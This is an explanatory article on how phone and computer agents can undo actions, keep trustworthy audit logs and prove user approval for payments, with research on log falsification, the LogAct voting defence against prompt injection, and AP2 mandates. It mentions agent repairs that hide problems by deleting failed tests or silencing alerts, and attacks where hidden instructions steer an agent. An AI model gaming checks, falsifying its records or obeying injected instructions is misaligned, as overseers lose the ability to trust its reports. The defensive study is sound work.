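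One of their tests resembles Ana's problem. An agent books flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no unwanted bookings in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and ordinary agents in none. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that current systems can fail at even a simple saga.

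Perera and colleagues also removed the limits on SagaLLM's planning in a test with a permanent machine failure. SagaLLM kept making new plans, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating steps and used five million tokens before it gave up. The researchers had to repair and partly rewrite SagaLLM's published code to run it, so their changes may explain some of this result. A developer should still limit recovery attempts.

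RAC has its own serious weakness, because it treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating tool. It would therefore act as if a message sent to Ana's friends had no effect. In most of the tests, RAC also relied on a language model to match each tool with its compensating tool.

*Mnemosyne*, which Chang and Geng published after SagaLLM, uses code to run the same fixed checks on a model's repairs as on its other proposals. Four models proposed 40 repairs to plans already under way. The code accepted 24 and rejected 16, including some that would have changed more of the plan than the rules allowed. None of the accepted repairs broke the rules, which is reassuring about the code. It doesn't show that the repairs were good, though, because the same rules define what counts as a violation.

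The rules also stop a repair from hiding the problem that prompted it, for example by deleting a failed test or silencing an alert. In a comparison with Temporal, a widely used program for running long tasks, the usual safeguards let through all three faulty changes. One hid a problem in this way, one relied on outdated information, and one cancelled something that later work needed. Adding *Mnemosyne*'s checks stopped all three and still let a valid repair through. Chang and Geng chose these cases to show what their checks add, so the result doesn't measure how common such faults are.

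Researchers have only begun to test whether agents can clean up after serious mistakes. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) introduces BackBench, a set of 50 scenarios on Ubuntu computers in which an agent might have to recover deleted files, deal with exposed personal data or remove a malicious program. There may be several ways to recover, so the agent has to consider what people care about as well as whether the computer is safe again. Of 435 works coded for the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 provided any way to roll back.

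### What phones and computers can undo

Apple added a protocol called `UndoableIntent` to App Intents in 2025. An action that adopts it gets access to the app's undo manager, the component behind the Undo command. The developer registers code that reverses the action, and the user can undo it with the usual gesture. If Ana's calendar app supports this, she can undo a change her agent made the same way she undoes her own.

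The developer still has to write the reversing code and make it check for later edits. An app's list of undoable actions normally disappears when the app closes. `UndoableIntent` covers one action in one app, so undoing the calendar change wouldn't cancel the reservation at Trattoria Verde.

Other features protect data even if the developer has done nothing for agents:

- **Trash folders** keep deleted items for a limited time. The iPhone's Photos app keeps them for about 30 days. An agent that deletes files with a terminal command usually bypasses the trash.
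- **Version histories** keep earlier copies of a document. They would help if an agent overwrote Ana's notes, but restoring an old version can hide newer edits by other people.
- **Backups** can bring back whole folders. On a Mac, Time Machine makes hourly copies, but only after the user has set it up and while the backup disk is available.
- **Restore points** in Windows System Restore cover system files and settings. They don't bring back personal documents, so they wouldn't have saved the law professor's lecture notes.

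Companies can buy broader protection. According to IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026), the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that reverses an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. A Rubrik manager warned that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

For such actions, an agent needs to know which function reverses which. Android's standard description of an app function has no field for this, and a field that a developer added would only be a hint. The Model Context Protocol's four behaviour hints don't name a reverse function either. Perera and colleagues therefore added their own annotation, which a restaurant could use like this:

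```json
{
  "name": "book_table",
  "annotations": {
    "x-compensation-tool": "cancel_booking"
  }
}
```

With this line, an agent doesn't have to guess the right tool from its name. But the annotation doesn't show which booking number to pass, what the cancellation costs or when the terms change. An agent could follow it correctly at 12:01 on Friday and lose Ana's 60 euros. For the annotation to be useful for her errand, the booking's result would also have to include the refund deadline, and the agent would have to check it before every attempt to cancel.

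## Keeping a record of what the agent did

To cancel Saturday's table in time, Ana's agent needs the booking number and the refund deadline, so some software must have saved them. Ana needs a record too. If she finds a 60-euro payment to "TV Gastro" on her bank statement two weeks after the dinner and doesn't recognise the name, she will want to know whether her agent made the payment and whether she agreed to it.

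### From questions to fields

| Question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | The action, its outcome, and the times of the call and the reply |
| In which app or service? | The name of the app or server |
| With what arguments? | Every argument, and where the agent got it |
| At whose request? | The user, the words of the request, and the agent with its version |
| Under which approval? | The rule that applied, the text on the confirmation screen, the user's answer, and what the answer covers |
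| Can it be undone? | The reversing action, its cost and its deadline |

A complete entry for Ana's deposit could look like this:

```json
{
  "entry": 17,
  "errand": "dinner-to-saturday",
  "before": {
    "time": "Wednesday 16:42:07",
    "user": "ana",
    "agent": "phone assistant 4.1",
    "request": "Move the dinner to Saturday",
    "service": "Trattoria Verde",
    "action": "book_table",
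    "arguments": {
      "table_for": 4,
      "time": "Saturday 20:00",
      "deposit_eur": 60
    },
    "sources": {
      "service": "web search",
      "table_for": "calendar",
      "time": "restaurant's reply",
      "deposit_eur": "restaurant's reply"
    },
    "rule": "ask if there is a deposit",
    "approval": {
      "shown": "Pay 60 euros to \"Trattoria Verde\" and book a table for 4 on Saturday at 20:00. Full refund until Friday 12:00, no refund after that.",
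      "answer": "Pay 60 euros",
      "time": "Wednesday 16:41:52",
      "covers": "this call only"
    },
    "idempotency_key": "dinner-to-saturday-book-1"
  },
  "after": {
    "time": "Wednesday 16:42:09",
    "outcome": "booked",
    "booking_id": "verde-882",
    "payee": "TV Gastro",
    "payment_reference": "TV-40913",
    "undo": {
      "action": "cancel_booking",
      "free_until": "Friday 12:00",
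      "cost_after_eur": 60
    }
  }
}
```

The phone saves the "before" part of the record just before it calls the restaurant and adds the "after" part when the reply arrives. If no reply comes, the "after" part is missing, and a reviewer can see that the outcome is unknown.

The entry contains the text of the confirmation screen, not just `approved: true`. If Ana later says that nobody told her about the deposit, a reviewer can check what the screen showed. The payment reference in the entry also appears on her bank statement, so she can match the two even though the restaurant's company has a different name from the restaurant.

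The log should also record blocked tool calls. When the agent tried to message a phone number it found in a calendar invitation, the check returned "deny" and no message went out, so the log entry may be the only sign that someone attacked the agent.

### Who writes the record

In most agents, the program that runs the model's tool calls (the harness) also writes the log. For *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model check the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider can verify without trusting the framework. It found no such record, though three frameworks kept a log that could only grow, because the framework itself wrote that log. A model from another company judged the same code and also found no framework that passed.

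Such logs can have gaps even when nobody is trying to hide anything. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its log lacked calls that the model had made. The rejected calls never ran, so the gaps themselves did no harm. But the logs looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside SWE-agent.

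In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (October 2026), Zhao proves that no method that reads only the agent's own log can reliably detect an action the agent left out of it. Suppose Ana's agent messages her three friends and logs all three messages. In a second case, it also messages a stranger but doesn't log that message. The two logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases. But the claim "the agent messaged only Ana's friends" is true in the first case and false in the second, so a rule that is never wrong must answer "undecidable".

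The solution is a record that the agent doesn't write. In Zhao's invented example, a company claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent keeps a log, a separate server stores the approvals, and a mail gateway records every delivery. An auditor compares the three records for four emails with attachments:

| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
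| First | All three agree on the recipient and the attachment, and a person approved the email before it went out. | It followed the rule. |
| Second | The agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server has no approval for this email. | It broke the rule. |
| Third | The agent logged no approval, and the company has lost the server's records for that hour. | Undecidable |
| Fourth | The gateway delivered an email that isn't in the agent's log, from an account that a person may also have used. | Undecidable |

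If the server's records are complete, the second email alone disproves the company's claim. To confirm the claim, the auditor would need a complete record of the emails and a matching approval for each one. The third email doesn't prove a violation, because its approval may have been in the lost records.

Ana's phone has the same problem as the fourth email. She and her agent use the same messaging account, so the service can show that a message went out but not which of them sent it.

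A logged confirmation proves little, as the second email also shows. According to Zhao, the confirmation shows only that the interface registered an event under someone's account, and even a proper approval doesn't show what the person understood. The entry for Ana's deposit can prove at most that someone tapped "Pay 60 euros" on her phone while certain words were on the screen, and people often approve such requests without reading them.

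Zhao's proofs assume that the agent's software may leave out actions but never invents any, and that the independent records are accurate. The first assumption may not hold, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness log things that never happened. Zhao also hasn't tested the method on a real agent.

The paper is still useful for judging products. "Our assistant never pays without asking" is too vague to check. Zhao asks for four things to be stated before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. For Ana's phone, a claim that meets these conditions could be: "In November, the assistant made no payment without an approval for the same payee and amount, under version 3 of our payment rules. The phone's operating system records the approvals and the bank records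 the payments. One payment without a matching approval refutes this claim." The bank would also have to mark which payments came from the assistant.

### What a hash chain can prove

Companies often describe their logs as "tamper-proof". They usually mean that the log uses a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the previous one:

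*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ),

where *e*ₙ is entry number *n*, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. If someone later changes the deposit in entry 17 from 60 euros to 6, *h*₁₇ changes, and so does every fingerprint after it.

But whoever controls the log can change an entry and then recalculate all the later fingerprints. The chain exposes the change only if someone else has a copy of a fingerprint, called a checkpoint, from before the change was made. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that stores checkpoints on a blockchain, so outsiders can verify the log without trusting the company that runs the agent.

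Neither the chain nor the checkpoint shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software wrote an entry for every action. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, then made aider falsify its log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

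### Comparing two records

A careful reader might still notice that something in a log is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues made a copy of each of 115 logs and removed, changed or added one item in the copy. They then showed the originals and the copies separately to three language models and to groups of three people, and asked whether anyone had altered the log:

| Reader | Altered logs recognised | Original logs wrongly called altered |
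|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini recognised more of the altered logs than the other models did, but it also flagged two in five of the genuine ones. The models were much better at using the logs to find what had gone wrong in a task, and succeeded in 74 to 91% of runs. A log that helps to find a fault can therefore still be poor evidence in a dispute.

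Dai and colleagues instead propose a second record, which they call a ledger. A separate program records everything that passes between the harness and the model, every program that starts, and every file that changes. Software then compares the ledger with the log to find items the harness left out, which appear only in the ledger, and items it changed or invented, which appear only in the log.

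In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before producing any of the logs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It found no invented items in the 84 unaltered logs, but it found missing calls in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers added more exceptions.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass. Attempts using new text never passed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from the same log did. After they changed one line of the rules, all 50 further attempts failed.

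A harness can also give the model false information. In 11 runs, the researchers' software changed the result of a failed test to "passed" before it reached the model, so the ledger's record of the conversation also contained the false result. The change was still detectable because the ledger had also recorded the code that the failed test returned to the operating system. Ana therefore needs both a record of the agent's conversation and evidence from the places where its actions took effect.

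The tests covered short coding tasks on computers that the researchers controlled. An agent on a phone acts mostly through other companies' services, but those services already keep records:

| Step | Independent record | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel Friday's table | The restaurant's booking system | Whether Ana or her agent cancelled |
| Book Saturday's table | Trattoria Verde's booking system and Ana's bank | What Ana saw before she approved the deposit |
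| Message three friends | The messaging service and the friends' phones | Whether Ana or her agent wrote the messages |
| Move the calendar entry | The calendar's change history, if it has one | Why the entry moved |

Ana could check the deposit by comparing her agent's log with the bank's records. Every payment the bank attributes to the agent should have an entry in the log, and every payment in the log should appear in the bank's records.

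### Writing the entry before the action

Software can also block an action until it has saved an entry for it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) requires this for every action and states that no action can then run without leaving evidence. That holds only if the rule covers every way the agent can act. If Ana's agent can also tap the restaurant's "Book" button through screen automation, the rule has to cover those taps too.

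Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, build a whole agent around this idea. They work at Meta and published the design in April. Their agent works in four stages, each of which adds to a shared log:

1. The model reads the user's request or the last result, and its software logs the action the model wants to take.
2. One or more voters check the planned action and log their votes.
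3. A decider counts the votes and logs "commit" or "abort".
4. An executor runs the action if the decision was "commit", and logs the result.

Each part can add only certain kinds of entry to the log. The executor runs code written by the model, so it is the part an attacker is most likely to take over. It can log results but not votes or decisions. In the complete design, the voters and the decider also run on separate systems that the executor can't reach.

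Balakrishnan and colleagues tested LogAct on AgentDojo, the benchmark with malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data. They used a model from 2024, because a newer one resisted all the attacks by itself:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model without voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 seconds |
| With a voter that follows fixed rules | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 seconds |
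| With a second voter, a language model that can overrule the first | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 seconds |
| Newer model without voters | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 seconds |

The remaining 1.4% of attacks required no action, so there was nothing to vote on. The low figure is less impressive because a language model wrote the fixed rules after looking at the 2024 model's runs on the same benchmark. The newer model may also have seen the benchmark in training, so its 0% doesn't show that it would resist new attacks.

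In the third setup, one vote in favour was enough to let an action run. This restored most of the harmless tasks that the rules had blocked, but it also lets an attacker who deceives the language model get past the rules. For a payment like Ana's deposit, the decider should require both votes, which LogAct allows.

Logging an action before taking it also helps after a crash. In one test, an agent was calculating checksums, a kind of fingerprint, for 2,000 folders when the researchers stopped it. A second agent read the log, looked at the output file, and found that the first had finished 1,184 folders. It also noticed why the first agent had been slow, wrote faster code, and finished the remaining 816 in 0.36 seconds.

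That task was easy to resume because the output file showed how far the first agent had got. But if Ana's phone crashes just after logging the plan to book a table, the log shows that the agent was about to act, and only the restaurant can confirm whether it did. LogAct's executor therefore never repeats an unfinished action automatically. It logs that it has restarted, and the model has to investigate and propose a next step, which again needs votes.

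LogAct can't guarantee that the log is accurate. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that if a harmful action gets through and changes the executor, the executor can log false results from then on.

### Android's history of function calls

Android is in a good position to be an independent writer for calls through AppFunctions, because each call passes through the operating system on its way to the target app. It adds these calls to an access history. Liao, in *Merge "Add AppFunctionAccessDatabaseHelper" into main*, a change to Android's source code, defined what the history stores. It answers few of a reviewer's questions:

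| Question | What Android's history stores |
|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | The time and duration, but not the function's name or its outcome |
| In which app or service? | The target app |
| With what arguments? | Nothing |
| At whose request? | The agent's name and, if the agent supplies them, the type of request, a link to the conversation and an identifier that groups related calls |
| Under which approval? | Nothing |
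| Can it be undone? | Nothing |

If Ana's agent booked the table through AppFunctions, the history would show that Gemini used the Trattoria Verde app for two seconds on Wednesday at 16:42. If the agent cancelled the booking an hour later, the new row would look almost identical, and neither row would include the 60 euros.

Android has the missing information when it handles the call. According to aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a guide to the source code, the request includes the function's identifier and its parameters. Google could add them to the history without changing how apps work, although the history would then hold much more private data.

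The row also omits the call's outcome, although Android has that information. In *Record AppFunction access after execution*, MingWei added the code that writes the row after the call finishes, and it writes the same kind of row whether the function succeeded or returned an error. Because the row is written last, a crash during the call could leave the call unrecorded, a problem LogAct avoids by logging first.

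Some columns are also more trustworthy than others. Android checks the calling app's identity itself, so the agent can't easily pretend to be another app. But the agent supplies the type of request, which Android Developers' *AppInteractionAttribution* divides into a user's query, a task the user scheduled, and anything else. An agent following instructions hidden in a calendar invitation could label the call as Ana's own query. The link doesn't prove that Ana made the request either, because it opens a page in the agent's own app.

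Ana can't open this history as a file. Liao's *Add AppFunctionAccessHistoryProvider* limits it to software with permission to manage agents' access to apps, so the restaurant's app can't use it to check a disputed booking.

The first version of the code kept history rows for 30 days, but by March utzcoz had found a seven-day limit. Under that limit, Ana's row would disappear ten days before she looked at her bank statement. All of this comes from development code, so the version on her phone may differ.

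Screen automation is probably missing from this history, since utzcoz found that it shares no code with AppFunctions. Android now also has a broader "App Interaction history", which Android Developers' *AppInteractionContract* mentions without listing its columns. The name suggests that it could cover more than function calls, but Google's reference doesn't specify whether it includes taps made through screen automation.

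### What users can see

While Gemini operates an app's screen, Android shows a notification that the user can't dismiss. Google also promised in *Android's Agentic Future* to add a history to the Privacy Dashboard, the settings page that shows which apps have used the camera or location. The history would show which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. Ana would have until Thursday afternoon to see that Gemini had used the restaurant's app on Wednesday.

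The activity history wasn't ready in the late-August test version of Android. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) found a new settings page for agents that can get information or act in apps, but the page was still empty. Google released the finished update in November, and the activity history may have been included or may come later.

Apple's existing reports are mostly about data. App Privacy Report, which Apple added to iOS in 2021, shows when apps used things like the camera, photos or contacts in the past seven days, and which internet domains they connected to. Apple Intelligence Report, from 2024, lets users export a list of the requests their phone has sent to Apple's AI servers. Both are older than Siri AI, and neither was designed to show what an assistant did inside another app. When a developer asked in June whether Apple supports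 an audit trail of Siri AI's actions, Apple's engineer didn't answer the question.

A developer can still log Siri's calls in the app's own code. The restaurant's app, for example, could record when its booking action ran and with what arguments. This would give Ana a second record of what happened in that app, but she would have to collect one from every app involved to reconstruct the errand.

Under Microsoft's late-2025 principles for agents on Windows, agents should log their activities, and Windows should be able to verify those activities with a tamper-evident log. This is a design goal and doesn't show what a user can open today. But agent workspace already helps record who performed an action, because the agent's separate user account lets Windows distinguish a file the agent deleted from one Ana deleted.

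### A full log is a sensitive file

Privacy is a bigger obstacle to keeping better records than storage. LogAct produced only about 80 kilobytes of log in a 30-second task, and 70 of those were the agent's standing instructions. But a complete log of Ana's errands would contain her friends' phone numbers, her messages, her restaurants and her medical appointments, so anyone who stole it would have most of her private life in one file.

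Android's own records show how designers trade detail against time. The last two rows below come from Android Authority's *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside* (2026), which describes logs of the part of Android that processes private data for AI features on the phone:

| Record | Detail | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| History of function calls | Agent, app and time | 7 days in the March code |
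| Planned history in the Privacy Dashboard | Assistant and app | 24 hours |
| Private Compute Core, "limited" | Less | Up to 3 days |
| Private Compute Core, "detailed" | More | Up to 12 hours |

A single time limit for everything the phone stores doesn't suit Ana well. She may need the amount, the payee and the record of her approval for months, in case she disputes the payment. She probably doesn't need the text of her messages once the dinner is over, so the phone could delete it earlier.

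Removing text from an old entry would break the hash chain, so a developer can store private text separately and put only its fingerprint in the entry. The phone can then delete the text and leave the chain intact. In Zhao's example, the agent's log contains the fingerprint of an email attachment instead of the attachment. For short values such as phone numbers, the software has to mix in a secret random value before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and find the one that matches.

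Encryption allows finer control over who sees what. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every entry and can reveal entries one at a time. Ana could show her bank the entry for the deposit without showing the bank her messages to friends.

The second record creates a privacy problem because another party now has data about Ana. Zhao recommends that the record contain only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on access and storage time. To check payments, for example, the second writer needs the payee, the amount and the approval, but not the guest list.

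A log can also carry an attack. If the agent copies text from a stranger's invitation into an entry, it copies any hidden instructions too, and a model that later reads the log to recover from a crash or answer a user's question may follow them. Software should therefore mark such text as untrusted in the log as well, and use ordinary code rather than a model to answer simple questions about amounts and dates.

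### Standards and law

Developers have no finished common format for these records. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about how software is running, includes conventions for generative AI. In the versions from 2025, a tool call had a standard name and identifier, but its arguments and result were optional because they could contain private data. The conventions mainly help developers find faults. A developer using them to record Ana's deposit would have to add fields for her approval and the refund deadline.

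The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has several relevant drafts. *Agent Flight Recorder* mentions one that defines a hash-chained format for agents' audit records. Another, the AI Identity Management System, became a working-group draft in September. It requires tamper-evident records and lists seven minimum fields. According to Zhao, the fields include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as a recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing who received Ana's 60 euros.

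Under the same draft, a confirmation in the agent's interface doesn't count as authorisation by itself and must be tied to a permission from a separate server. Zhao suggests tying each approval to exact arguments and adding those arguments to the minimum fields. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

The international standard for logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. A European standard on the same subject, prEN 18229-1, was going through approval at the end of September. Neither was finished, so companies couldn't yet treat them as a settled list of fields to log.

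The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Lawmakers postponed this duty in July 2026. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Zhao points out that the act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

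An assistant that moves a dinner booking isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the logging duty normally won't apply to the one on Ana's phone. It could apply to a similar agent that a company sells for screening job applicants. EU data protection law also gives Ana the right to request the personal data that companies hold about her. She could use that right to get her booking record from Trattoria Verde, but it doesn't require anyone to have recorded her approval.

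## Proving what the user authorised in a purchase

Saturday's deposit is the only step of Ana's errand where other people have a financial reason to keep proof of her approval. If she later denies agreeing to it, the restaurant, her bank or the maker of her agent could lose 60 euros. Payment companies have therefore begun to combine a condition, an approval and a record in one signed document.

A digital signature is a value that software calculates from a document and a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that exact document, because changing a single character makes the check fail.

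Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open format for such documents, in September 2025. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, began developing standards from AP2 and a Mastercard design called Verifiable Intent. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the current version, 0.2, assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. It treats every language model, including the user's own agent, as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code to do the checking.

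### When Ana is present

Ana approves two documents, which AP2 calls mandates. The checkout mandate covers what she is buying and goes to the restaurant. The payment mandate covers the amount, payee and card, and goes to the companies that handle the money. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), a guide to using AP2 with a common format for shopping by agents, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

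The purchase then runs as follows:

1. The agent finds a table at Trattoria Verde. The restaurant returns a checkout with the price and terms, signed with its own key.
2. The agent fills in both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must work without a language model. It could belong to the phone, a banking app or a separate part of the agent's app.
3. The screen shows Ana the details. She confirms with her face or a PIN, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the restaurant's signed checkout, so neither works for a different booking.
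4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the provider of Ana's digital wallet, which checks it and returns a token that stands in for her card number.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the restaurant, which compares the mandate with the current booking and starts the payment.
6. The restaurant's payment processor checks the payment mandate and charges the card. The processor and the restaurant each return a signed receipt.

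Ana's own rules already required the software to save the exact call she approved and run nothing else. AP2 adds outside companies that check the match for themselves, and leaves each of them with part of the proof:

| Who | What they receive | What they can later prove |
|---|---|---|
| Trattoria Verde | The checkout mandate | Someone with a trusted key approved this table at this price and on these terms. |
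| Ana's wallet provider, and sometimes the card network | The payment mandate and payment receipt | Someone with a trusted key approved 60 euros from this card to this payee, and the payment succeeded or failed. |
| The payment processor | The payment mandate | The payment belongs to this checkout. |
| Ana's agent | Both mandates and both receipts | All of the above |

The card network never learns what Ana bought, because the payment mandate contains only the hash of the checkout. This protects her privacy, but in a dispute somebody has to bring the payment mandate and the checkout mandate together. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lists the checks to make then. It does not specify how long each company must keep its documents or how a bank would get the checkout mandate from the restaurant.

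The table refers to "someone with a trusted key" because the key may not be Ana's. In one version of AP2's design, she has a digital credential from an issuer such as her bank, and the trusted surface signs with it. In the other, the agent's maker signs with its own key after collecting her consent on its screen. The second version is simpler to set up, but the restaurant has only the maker's assurance that Ana agreed. If Ana's dispute is with the maker, the signed mandate has the same weakness as any log the maker writes about itself.

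### What Ana signs before she leaves

Suppose Ana has a meeting on Wednesday afternoon and wants the agent to book without her. She can sign "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished purchase. For a deposit of up to 60 euros, they could look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
    "constraints": [
      {
        "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
        "allowed": [{ "id": "verde", "name": "Trattoria Verde" }]
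      },
      {
        "type": "checkout.line_items",
        "items": [{
          "id": "saturday-table",
          "acceptable_items": [
            { "id": "sat-1930-4", "title": "Table for 4, Saturday 19:30" },
            { "id": "sat-2000-4", "title": "Table for 4, Saturday 20:00" }
          ],
          "quantity": 1
        }]
      }
    ],
    "cnf": "the agent's public key",
    "exp": "Wednesday 19:00"
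  },
  {
    "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
    "constraints": [
      { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 6000 },
      {
        "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
        "allowed": [{ "id": "verde", "name": "Trattoria Verde" }]
      },
      {
        "type": "payment.reference",
        "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the checkout mandate"
      }
    ],
    "cnf": "the agent's public key",
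    "exp": "Wednesday 19:00"
  }
]
```

The keys, the hash and the expiry times are in words here, where real mandates have codes and numbers.

Once the agent has found a table, it writes "closed" mandates with the final details and signs them with its own key. The restaurant and the wallet provider receive both the open and closed mandates, and their code compares them. A deposit of 61 euros fails the check. A thief who copies the open mandates can't use them without the agent's key.

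**The units are easy to get wrong.** The limit above is 6000 because `amount_range` is in cents, but AP2's short example for that field gives a maximum of 100.50 dollars. A separate `budget` limit, for repeated payments, seems to be in whole dollars. A developer who wrote 6000 in the wrong field could authorise 6,000 euros instead of 60. The trusted surface should therefore show Ana the amount as the payment companies will interpret it.

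AP2 also has no standard limit for the date, the time or the number of guests. The mandates above work only if Trattoria Verde gives each table its own item number and the agent knows those numbers before Ana leaves. If she signed only the 60-euro limit and the restaurant's name, the agent could book a table for two on Sunday without breaking any limit.

Developers can define new limits, such as one on booking dates. A restaurant that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as not met, and can return an error requiring Ana to approve the final booking herself. This is less convenient for her, but it is the right default.

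If Ana hasn't chosen a restaurant, she can list several she would accept. The agent then reveals only the entry that applies, so Trattoria Verde doesn't find out which competitors she considered. She could also leave the choice of restaurant open, but then a page with hidden instructions could steer the agent to any restaurant that charges 60 euros or less.

The 60-euro limit applies to each payment. AP2 forbids an agent from using an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the last attempt failed, but the agent's own software has to enforce this rule. Wallet providers and networks may reject a second payment, but they don't have to. AP2 suggests that developers have ordinary code control the agent's key, so that a misled model can't sign twice.

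No mandate covers the 40-euro fee for cancelling Friday's table. The restaurant already has Ana's card details and can charge the fee under the terms she accepted when she booked. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that card networks call this a merchant-initiated transaction. The agent only sends a cancellation, which isn't a payment, so Ana still needs her own rule that the agent must ask her before cancelling.

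AP2 recommends that agents let users see and manage their active mandates. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes a similar feature in the American Express app, which lets cardholders manage the agents linked to their cards and review outstanding purchase intentions.

### Known weaknesses

AP2's published threat analysis covers attackers who steal a mandate, attach it to another purchase or change the payment in transit. The hashes and signatures stop these attacks if every company makes the required checks. According to the analysis, an injected instruction can still make the agent pick a malicious product or a bad deal. The limits Ana signed then cap the loss, so her protection depends largely on how well she wrote them.

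Massar's *Agentic Protocol Fragility* makes a different criticism, that the evidence may not last. Someone who buys shoes on a phone and wants to return them from a laptop can't use the phone's signing key, because it never leaves the phone. Someone who switches to another company's agent can't take the old purchase records with them. If the agent's maker has shut down by the time of a dispute, part of the evidence may be lost.

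Massar sells infrastructure meant to solve this problem. The criticism was of version 0.1, and some of it is weaker now. In version 0.2, the open mandate contains the agent's public key, so a bank can check the agent's signature even if the maker no longer exists. But if the maker also signed on Ana's behalf, the bank needs the maker's public key too, which somebody must have kept. The laptop problem also seems manageable, since shops routinely accept returns with an order number. Version 0.2 still sets no rules for storage.

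### Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from late 2025, ties a payment to the user's wishes by giving the merchant three things to check. FBT Gibbons describes them as a signature showing that Visa has approved the agent, an object linking the agent to a known customer, and a signed hash of the payment details. If the agent tries to spend more than the customer allowed, the protocol rejects the payment before authorisation.

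OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a payment token that works for only one merchant and one total. The model never receives the card details. If Ana's agent had such a token for 60 euros at Trattoria Verde, it couldn't spend the money elsewhere. Stripe also asks the seller to approve each order. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, reports that Stripe declines the payment if the seller doesn't reply within four seconds. The seller's approval prevents orders it can't fill, but doesn't show whether Ana wanted the order.

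| Approach | What ties the payment to the user's wishes | Who answers for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Two signed mandates, linked to the merchant's signed checkout | AP2 supplies evidence and leaves liability to the payment networks. |
| Visa | An approved agent, a known customer and signed payment details | The cardholder, under rules from April 2026 |
| Mastercard | Verifiable Intent, with which users authorise and control an agent's actions | Its public transaction rules didn't mention agents as of April 2026. |
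| OpenAI and Stripe | A token for one merchant and one total | This depends on the rules of the network that carries the payment. |

The approaches may converge. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to be compatible with AP2, according to the FIDO Alliance, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group writing FIDO's payment specifications. Meanwhile, Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were already making live purchases at participating merchants in Europe.

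AP2 is less established. Its code samples use simulated payment providers, and its documentation describes fully delegated purchases as coming in the near future. The current version of UCP's *AP2 Mandates* extension works only if the business and the agent's platform both declare support for it, so Ana can't assume it will work at a neighbourhood restaurant.

### Who bears the loss

Card networks and shops have begun to settle this question in their own rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April. The framework, as quoted by TinyFish, makes the cardholder responsible for the agent provider's actions "as if the Cardholder initiated the Transaction". The provider must also register with Visa, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and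 keep records, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) by the American law firm Goodwin.

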